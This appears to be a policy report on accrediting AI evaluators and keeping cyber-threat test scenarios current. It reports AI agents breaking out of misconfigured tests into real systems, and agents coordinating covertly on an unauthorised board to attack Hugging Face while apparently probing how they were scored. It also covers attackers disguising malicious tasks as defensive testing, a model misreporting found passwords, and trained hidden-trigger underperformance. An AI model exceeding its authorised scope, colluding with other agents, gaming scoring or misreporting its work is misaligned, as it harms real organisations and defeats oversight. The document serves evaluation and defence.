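To test whether applicants can draw out a model's full ability, the accreditor could give them a model that other teams have already tested thoroughly, without telling them the best score so far. An applicant who gets 5% on a task where others reached 71% with the same model isn't ready to report that a new model is safe.

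Accreditors could test applicants' grasp of statistics by giving them raw results and asking them to write the conclusion. If a model failed all 20 attempts at a task, a careful evaluator would say that its true success rate could still be as high as about 14% (at the usual 95% confidence level, assuming the attempts were independent), while a careless one might say that the model can't do the task. The difference matters a great deal when an attacker, such as a ransomware gang, can keep trying.

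*Secure handling of access.* An evaluator with a version of a model that doesn't refuse requests is an attractive target for thieves. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) give the most detailed account of this danger in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They work with the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, and based the study on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all. Google supported the project.

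Hurel and colleagues list seven risks from giving outsiders access:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure of sensitive material
- compromise of login details
- access that continues after it should have ended.

They then rate how severe each risk is under six types of access, which range from sending prompts to inspecting the model's internals, its training data or the computers it runs on. For each risk, they suggest technical, procedural or contractual controls and say whether the developer, the evaluator or both should be responsible. An accreditor could use this to set requirements that fit the access an evaluator needs for its work. For example, a team that only sends prompts shouldn't need the same security as one that can copy the model.

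Many of the controls are easy to inspect. Charnock and colleagues mention company-managed devices, session time limits, two-factor authentication, staff vetting, activity logs and a procedure for withdrawing access. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) shows that an outside auditor has already examined the security of its testing platform. A Type 1 report covers the design of an organisation's controls at one date, so an accreditor should eventually ask for a Type 2 report, which covers whether the controls worked over several months.

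Security rules can also damage independence. If evaluators have to work on the developer's laptops, the developer may be able to read their notes. Charnock and colleagues warn that too much control over notes, records and access could make an assessment less credible. The accreditor could approve the evaluator's own devices, which would give the developer less reason to insist on supplying them.

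Even a thorough examination would leave some doubt about what a competent evaluator's results mean. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure test results are informative about behaviour outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that evaluations are less accurate for systems of several agents than for a single model. An accreditor could therefore be fairly confident in certifying a team to run question sets, but should be more cautious in certifying a team to run long tests of many agents, and should do so for a shorter period.

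Evaluators may also do only what the accreditor checks. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to meet a legal requirement. A fixed examination would encourage this, so the accreditor should change its exercises often and keep some of them secret.

### Proficiency tests without an answer key

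Accredited laboratories in other fields take proficiency tests. An organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories, each measures it separately, and the organiser compares the results with the correct value. AI evaluators' results for a new frontier model can't be compared with a correct value, because nobody knows the full extent of what the model can do.

One solution is for the organiser to create a model whose abilities it knows. It could train a small model to do a harmless task well when the prompt contains a certain phrase, and badly otherwise. Evaluators who don't know the phrase would have to work out that the model can do the task better than it appears to. This would test whether they can detect deliberate underperformance, which is among the hardest parts of the work.

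An accreditor would need many such models to tell good evaluators from lucky ones. Suppose an evaluator receives ten models, each of which has a 50% chance of having a hidden ability, and must sort at least eight correctly to pass. An evaluator who only guessed would pass about 5% of the time, which is acceptable. But a fairly good evaluator, with an 80% chance of sorting each model correctly, would fail about a third of the time. An accreditor should allow repeat attempts with new models, or use the results to spot weak evaluators but not as the only ground for refusing accreditation.

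A second method uses real frontier models. Several evaluators test the same model on the same scenario without conferring, and a referee checks that each claimed success is genuine. In tests of ability, a result shows only the minimum a model can do, so the highest confirmed score is the best available estimate. A team that repeatedly gets scores far below it is probably poor at drawing out a model's abilities.

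This wouldn't catch a mistake that all the teams share. It also wouldn't work as well for tests of behaviour, where a team may get an alarming result because its scenario was misleading. For those, the organiser could ask evaluators for predictions that can be checked later, such as how often the model will ignore a warning in its first three months of real use. Evaluators who say they are 90% sure should be right about 90% of the time. This takes longer and needs data from the developer, but the answers would come from real use instead of the test.

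The joint testing by the international network of government institutes is the closest existing exercise to a proficiency test, though it isn't one. Adan and colleagues examined the roles of all ten members in the network's three published exercises and found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In the 2025 exercise on AI agents, which Singapore and the United Kingdom led, Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated material into Kiswahili, but there is no record that they ran a model.

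That is a sensible way to share the work of building a test, but it can't show whether the Kenyan institute, or any other contributor, would get the right result alone. For a proficiency test, every institute would need to be given the same model, the same access and enough computing power to run everything itself. Otherwise, the test would partly measure each institute's funding.

### Tests that reached real systems

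The RUSI study is mainly about people misusing their access to a model. In 2026, the more urgent problem was what models did during tests. The attack on Hugging Face was not the only case.

In July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported. Models from Meta and Google also reached real systems in tests run by Irregular. At the UK's AI Security Institute, a review of 122 runs found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them.

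Anthropic said in its August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations afterwards and had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. OpenAI promised to review its arrangements with outside testers. Anthropic's halt was a reasonable precaution, but outsiders couldn't test its models' hacking ability while it lasted. A containment failure in one test can therefore reduce access for evaluators who had nothing to do with it.

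Irregular and the AI Security Institute would probably both have passed any reasonable test of their knowledge. An evaluator's status, whether private or official, therefore does not prove that it can contain a model. If accreditation certified only the organisation, a developer might wrongly treat the certificate as a reason to skip its own checks.

An accreditor could instead require evidence about each dangerous test. Before a cyber evaluation starts, someone outside the team should try to reach the internet from inside the test environment and confirm that they can't. If the test needs a connection, the evaluator should list the permitted addresses, and a second person should approve them. Someone with the authority to stop the run should watch it live. Hurel and colleagues recommend the security principle of "assume breach", which means planning for the first barrier to fail. Here, that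 would mean putting a second barrier between the model and computers outside the test.

The British figures suggest that such precautions will often be needed. Unsanctioned actions occurred in about 8% of the runs. If the same rate applied to another evaluator's tests, which is a large assumption because models and tasks differ so much, that evaluator would have an 82% chance of at least one unsanctioned action in any 20 runs. At that rate, an accreditor that withdrew recognition after any unsanctioned action would soon have withdrawn it from every evaluator.

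It would be better to judge evaluators on whether the barriers held, how quickly someone stopped the run, and whether the evaluator told the people affected. Evaluators will report incidents more readily if doing so doesn't ruin them. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, provided they follow established best practice. An accreditor could make containment part of that condition. An evaluator that had checked the environment and promptly reported a failure would then keep its protection, but would lose it if it had skipped the check.

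After a serious failure, the accreditor could suspend an evaluator's permission to run connected cyber tests while letting its other work continue. The evaluator Irregular, for example, could still mark question sets while it fixed a test environment. The accreditor would need the same power over government testers, which would be awkward if both were part of the same government. An outside reviewer, perhaps from another country's institute, could inspect the government testers' containment instead.

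## Can approved scenarios keep pace with changing threats?

Even a sound scenario run by a competent, independent evaluator goes out of date. Models may become too capable for the task to test them properly, attackers may change their methods, or an unlisted kind of threat may appear. All three happened between late 2025 and the end of 2026. An authority that had to approve every change might well fall behind, although evaluators who need no approval have fallen behind too.

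### How scenarios age

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has documented models outgrowing one of its tasks. Taking over its simulated company network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps in April and was the first model to finish the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. By May, a newer version had finished it in 6 of 10.

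With only ten attempts each, the rise from 3 to 6 could easily be chance. But AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had never completed it, so the newer one was probably stronger. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

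In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Many misuse scenarios assume that people carry out the attack and ask a model for help with the hard parts. But Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work in this campaign and that people stepped in at only a few decision points. The attackers also split the job into innocent-looking tasks and told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security company.

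A set of questions about hacking would not have measured how much of an attack the AI could run by itself. A safeguard test made up of openly malicious requests would not have covered the disguised requests the attackers used. This account comes from Anthropic itself, which also reported that Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work, so the AI was not yet a reliable attacker.

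The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a new kind of threat. Official lists of risks already included loss of control over AI, but that category is much broader than a scenario in which agents in a developer's own test cooperate to break into another company. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored. An analyst who started from the motives of past attackers would probably not have anticipated that goal.

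These changes damage a test in different ways. When models outgrow a task, evaluators still learn that the models can do it, but not which model is more dangerous. When attackers change their methods, a test can keep giving reassuring results about an attack that nobody uses any more. A new kind of threat has no test. The published measurements of speed cover only growth in what models can do, which probably harms an existing test least. But that growth can also make a scenario relevant that analysts had dropped because they didn't expect AI to help with it.

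### How far models move during approval

Suppose, for illustration, that the length of task a model can complete doubles every four months, and that an authority takes six months to approve a scenario, which evaluators then use for a year. By *m* months after review begins, the length of task has grown by a factor of 2^(*m*/4). That factor is about 2.8 when evaluators first use the scenario and about 23 when they stop using it.

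In the invented case of the gang and the manufacturer, taking control of the network might take a skilled person ten hours. If the best model can manage one-hour tasks when the authority receives the scenario, the experts are right to call this step a bottleneck. The model would be able to manage 2.8-hour tasks when the scenario is first used, and ten-hour tasks about seven months later. For the last five months of the scenario's use, its central assumption would be false.

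A doubling time of four months is in line with recent estimates. For cyber tasks, AISI estimated 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the research firm Lyptus found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 and 9.8 months since 2019. For the broader range of software tasks, METR (2026) estimated 131 days since 2023. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports 3.6 months, citing METR's November update. The table applies each rate to the same invented schedule.

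| Measurement | Doubling time | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber tasks, November 2025 | 8 months | 1.7-fold | 4.8-fold |
| Lyptus, cyber tasks since 2024 | 5.7 months | 2.1-fold | 8.9-fold |
| AISI, cyber tasks, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 2.4-fold | 14-fold |
| METR, software tasks since 2023 | 131 days | 2.6-fold | 18-fold |
| METR's November update, as relayed by Faisal | 3.6 months | 3.2-fold | 32-fold |

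An authority that set a yearly review in November 2025 would have expected task lengths to grow 2.8-fold between reviews, but they would grow eightfold if they doubled every four months.

Nobody knows whether the pace will last. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of companies' computing budgets. The November figure does not show one yet. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a METR report which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks almost twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

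Tests may also exaggerate how fast models improve at real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites OpenAI's data on its staff's use of AI. In that data, the length of task that models reliably completed grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implied. Naam argues that test designers favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark. If he is right, when test results grow 23-fold, what a gang could do grows much less. But the practice network is also a clear-cut task that a computer can mark, so models would still outgrow it at roughly the speed METR measures.

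### Where the measurements run out

METR estimates how long a task a model can complete by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. In May 2026, it warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. It had very few tasks that long, and when a model fails hardly any of the longest tasks, there is little evidence of where its success rate would drop.

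AISI has the same problem. Only six tasks in the set it uses for these estimates take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. It did so under a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, which AISI keeps low to compare models over time. Without the limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate an estimate.

METR has since added much longer tasks, and Faisal reports that the best models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Even so, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. This matters to scenario reviewers because evaluators can see when a model has outgrown a test but not by how much, so they can't easily tell how hard the replacement should be.

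### Bank tests and legal deadlines

Bank regulators allow much longer intervals between tests. The EU's DORA law requires selected financial companies to undergo a threat-led test at least every three years, unless their authority sets a different interval. If task lengths doubled every four months, they would grow 512-fold in three years. This is not a forecast, but it shows how poorly a three-year interval would suit AI.

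The comparison is slightly unfair to the bank regulators, though, because three years is the time between a bank's tests, not the life of a scenario. Each test uses new scenarios, and in CBEST even the oldest intelligence is usually less than six months old when the attack ends. An AI authority that reused one scenario for every developer would work with older scenarios than the banks do.

The deadlines in AI law mostly determine who may test rather than which scenarios they use. California has until May 2027 to publish its criteria for IVOs, and auditors there don't have to register until 2029. The FRONTIER Act would require an IVO report at least every six months, and task lengths would grow 2.8-fold in that time. Slow deadlines for admitting evaluators do little harm to the scenarios as long as evaluators can change their tests in the meantime, but they would do much more harm if a legislature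 wrote a list of scenarios into the law.

### Ways to keep scenarios current

The simplest arrangement is a *fixed review date*. It is predictable and hard to avoid, but it takes a lot of specialists' time. Suppose an authority has 40 scenarios and each review takes two specialists three weeks. Yearly reviews would need about five full-time people, and reviews every four months would need about 16. In many of these reviews, the specialists would find that nothing important had changed.

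An authority can instead wait for a *trigger*, an event that starts a review. One trigger is saturation, when models score close to the maximum on a test. For example, according to results OpenAI published, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of tasks about exploiting software flaws, but 39% on a version built from flaws from the previous three months.

An incident can also prompt a review. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents acted against real people during one of them. The institute reassessed the design and security of its tests, and was resuming most of its evaluation work by 1 October, less than two months after it reported the incident.

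New intelligence about attackers is a third trigger, but only if somebody passes it on. A sudden jump in model ability is a fourth. The authority can't wait for companies to release new models before checking for such jumps, because the newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower and wasn't a new release.

Triggers save effort but can come too late. An authority might have planned to replace The Last Ones once a model could complete half of its steps on average. Opus 4.6 reached that point in February 2026, and Mythos Preview finished the whole attack two months later. AISI's next major range took five months to build, so the authority would have had to start on a replacement well before the trigger.

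If approved scenarios have expiry dates, whoever wants to keep one must renew it, so an overworked authority can't leave it in use by neglect. But a scenario may lapse before its replacement is ready, and a company may then claim that it no longer has anything to test. A partial solution is to keep treating a model's success at an expired scenario as evidence of danger, but to stop treating its failure as evidence of safety.

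*Provisional approval* lets evaluators use a scenario while reviewers finish examining it. This is faster, and the reviewers can read transcripts from real runs, where many faults first appear. But a company may have to delay a model because of a test that later turns out to be wrong. To limit the damage, the authority could require a second kind of evidence before acting on a provisional result.

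An authority can also *approve the method* and let evaluators change the scenarios, which is roughly what the FRONTIER Act would do. This removes most of the delay, but also most of the protection against a badly chosen scenario. The authority keeps a little more control if it sets in advance the outcome that evaluators must test for. OpenAI, for instance, defines its critical level for hacking partly as the ability to attack well-defended targets in new ways when given only a high-level goal. The definition can stay the same while the tests change, although people may disagree about which targets count as well defended once real defences improve.

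### Building tests that are too hard

The remaining option is to make a scenario too hard for current models, so that it lasts longer. AISI tried this with Zero Energy, a simulated research company with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI had expected it to stay hard for some time, according to RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026). But The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that models solved it the first time AISI used it.

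AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The range therefore gave no useful score between complete failure and success. A test that gives credit for partial progress, as The Last Ones does for its 32 steps, is more likely to show that a model is getting close to success.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post reports a time of just over five hours, which is probably for the quickest run. The range had no human defenders and the models' safeguards were off, so the result doesn't show that the models could defeat a well-defended company. A misconfigured router also gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended, even though Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had helped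 to review the range's security design. A later review of provisional results should catch this kind of fault.

It is also difficult to predict which challenges will be hard for models. Irregular sorts its challenges on real software and hardware into four difficulty levels. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy ones, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones, so these three labels did little to predict its success. Neither Sol nor GPT-6 Astra solved any in the top level, Elite. That level may remain useful for longer, but until a model or person solves a challenge, evaluators can't be sure that it is hard rather than broken.

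AI doesn't yet offer a quick way to write better tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November work, models designed new evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful.

A sensible authority would combine several of these mechanisms. It could use triggers for speed, expiry dates in case nobody notices a trigger, and provisional approval to get replacements into use. It would also need to pay people to build the next range while the current one still works. This is probably the most expensive part and the easiest to cut, because the authority would be paying for a test it doesn't need yet.

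### Two proposals from 2024

Triggers depend on someone hearing about a new danger in time. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) proposed a US government clearinghouse for reports of AI capabilities that could threaten public safety. These capabilities are called "dual-use" because many of them can also help defenders. Developers, evaluators and independent researchers would report their findings to a coordinator, who would pass important reports to the agencies able to respond. The agencies would be told privately before the public, which would give them time to prepare.

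This approach was modeled on the practice of reporting software flaws privately so they can be fixed before attackers learn of them. If a developer found before release that its AI model could exploit a common industrial controller, it could report this to the coordinator, who could warn the power companies that use the controller. An authority that approved threat scenarios could use the same report to start a review.

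Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought existing definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague. Companies afraid of liability might then report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, while others might keep quiet because they weren't sure the law would protect them.

Congress does not appear to have created the clearinghouse. The proposal was meant to build on reporting rules in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Parts of the idea exist elsewhere. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information with one another about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities, but that arrangement is private. California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act deal with reports of serious incidents, which usually come after a capability is discovered.

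Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, made the other proposal, which was for the EU to appoint vetted independent researchers to maintain and update standards for evaluating general-purpose AI. The standards would promote internal validity (the result is true within the test), external validity (it also holds outside the test), reproducibility, and portability (different organisations can run the test on their own systems).

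Paskov and colleagues warned that rigid standards could do more harm than no standards, because methods, models and dangers all keep changing. They suggested placing the taskforce within the AI Act's scientific panel or advisory forum.

No EU body of that name appears to exist. However, the EU's Code of Practice now asks companies for evaluations with three of the four qualities, namely internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The scientific panel also has the task of helping to develop evaluation methods. The EU still lacks a permanent group whose main job would be to notice when a standard had gone out of date. That group would have updated the rules for good tests but not the threat scenarios, so it would have worked best alongside a clearinghouse.

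### One scenario from trigger to retirement

A full cycle for the gang and the manufacturer might run as follows. All the dates and scores are invented.

In March, a new model takes control of the practice network in 18 of 20 attempts. That month, the police tell the authority that gangs have started buying administrators' passwords. Within a week, a reviewer reads the transcripts and confirms that the successes are real. The authority then decides that results from the old scenario can count only as evidence of danger, so a company can no longer cite a model's failure in it as evidence of safety.

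Analysts rewrite the scenario so that the gang starts with a password it has bought. The hardest steps now come later, when the gang must reach the backups and lock the files before anyone intervenes. The old practice network had no defenders, so the new task needs one with monitoring and an automatic response to intruders. An evaluator already has a practice network like this half built and adapts it in six weeks. Building a new one might take about five months.

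The authority gives provisional approval in May. To connect the old results with the new ones, evaluators run both versions on the same three models, with the same software, number of attempts and token limit.

| Model | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Released a year ago | 20% | 0% |
| Released six months ago | 60% | 10% |
| Newest | 90% | 40% |

In July, another model scores 80% on the new version, double the earlier 40%. A reader who had seen only the 90% from the old version might think that models had become less dangerous. The evaluators should publish the two series separately and label each result with its version. They shouldn't use a formula to convert old scores into new ones, since three models are far too few to establish one.

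When METR remeasured older models on its enlarged set of tasks in January 2026, the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Combining the old figures for early models with the new figures for later ones would have given the wrong trend. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still lists both sets of measurements.

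Comparisons like this require access to older models, which developers may have withdrawn, so evaluators should secure that access in their contracts. Evaluators also need to do a separate run with a generous token budget, because AISI's low limit makes results comparable but understates what a model can do. Safety decisions should use the higher of the two results.

In August, reviewers find a network fault that made the new task too easy. The evaluators fix it and retest the recent models, and the authority grants full approval until the following May. It also requires work on the next version to begin as soon as any model scores above 50% on the corrected task.

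By the next spring, the best models nearly always succeed, so the authority retires the scenario for frontier models, though it remains useful for weaker ones. Testing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on a retired scenario can show when an ability once limited to a few closely guarded models has become available to everyone. The AI Security Institute has used its ranges to estimate how far open-weight models are behind the frontier. It found that the gap in cyber ability had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for models released in early and mid-2025.

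### What each view predicts about speed

Two recent cases suggest that evaluators can take months to update their tests even when nobody has to approve the change, which is when supporters of voluntary rules would expect them to update fastest. METR warned in May that its tasks were too short and published results from longer ones in November. AISI said in April that ranges without defences would soon fail to separate the best models, and published its results from Zero Energy almost eight months later. Neither needed outside approval, so most of the delay probably came from building and running the tests.

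Approval would add to this delay, but how much depends on when the review starts. If evaluators spend five months building a range and the authority then takes six months to approve it, task lengths grow 6.7-fold before first use, at the four-month doubling rate. If reviewers work alongside the builders and add only one month, task lengths grow 2.8-fold. Central review therefore need not be very slow if the authority sees the first draft as well as the finished test.

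To test the voluntary view, someone would need to record when evidence of a problem first appeared, when an evaluator began work on a new scenario, when a developer's model was first tested on that scenario, and when the old scenario went out of use. The record should cover every evaluator, because slow ones are less likely to publish their dates voluntarily.

According to the licensing view, IVOs will keep their tests current to avoid losing clients or their licences. But a developer might prefer an IVO whose old tests give comforting results. Once licensing starts, the regulator could publish the age of every scenario in each IVO's reports and see whether IVOs with newer scenarios gain or lose clients.

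Supporters of a public authority would expect it to have an advantage mainly when attackers change their methods, because intelligence agencies may learn of the change first and the authority can update every company's test with one decision. To check this, one could measure the time between an agency learning of a new method and each developer testing against it. The agency could release the dates later without revealing the intelligence. If the agency had known about the method for a year before the scenario changed, its knowledge would have been of little use to the evaluators.

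There is one early example of how quickly testing can follow a new kind of threat. OpenAI established on 20 July 2026 that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. By September, OpenAI and AISI both had results from tests of whether models go beyond their authorised targets, although AISI may have designed its test before the attack. The developer and the government institute took about ten weeks at most, and both already had staff, models and test networks. An authority that had to wait for outsiders to submit a scenario would probably have taken longer.
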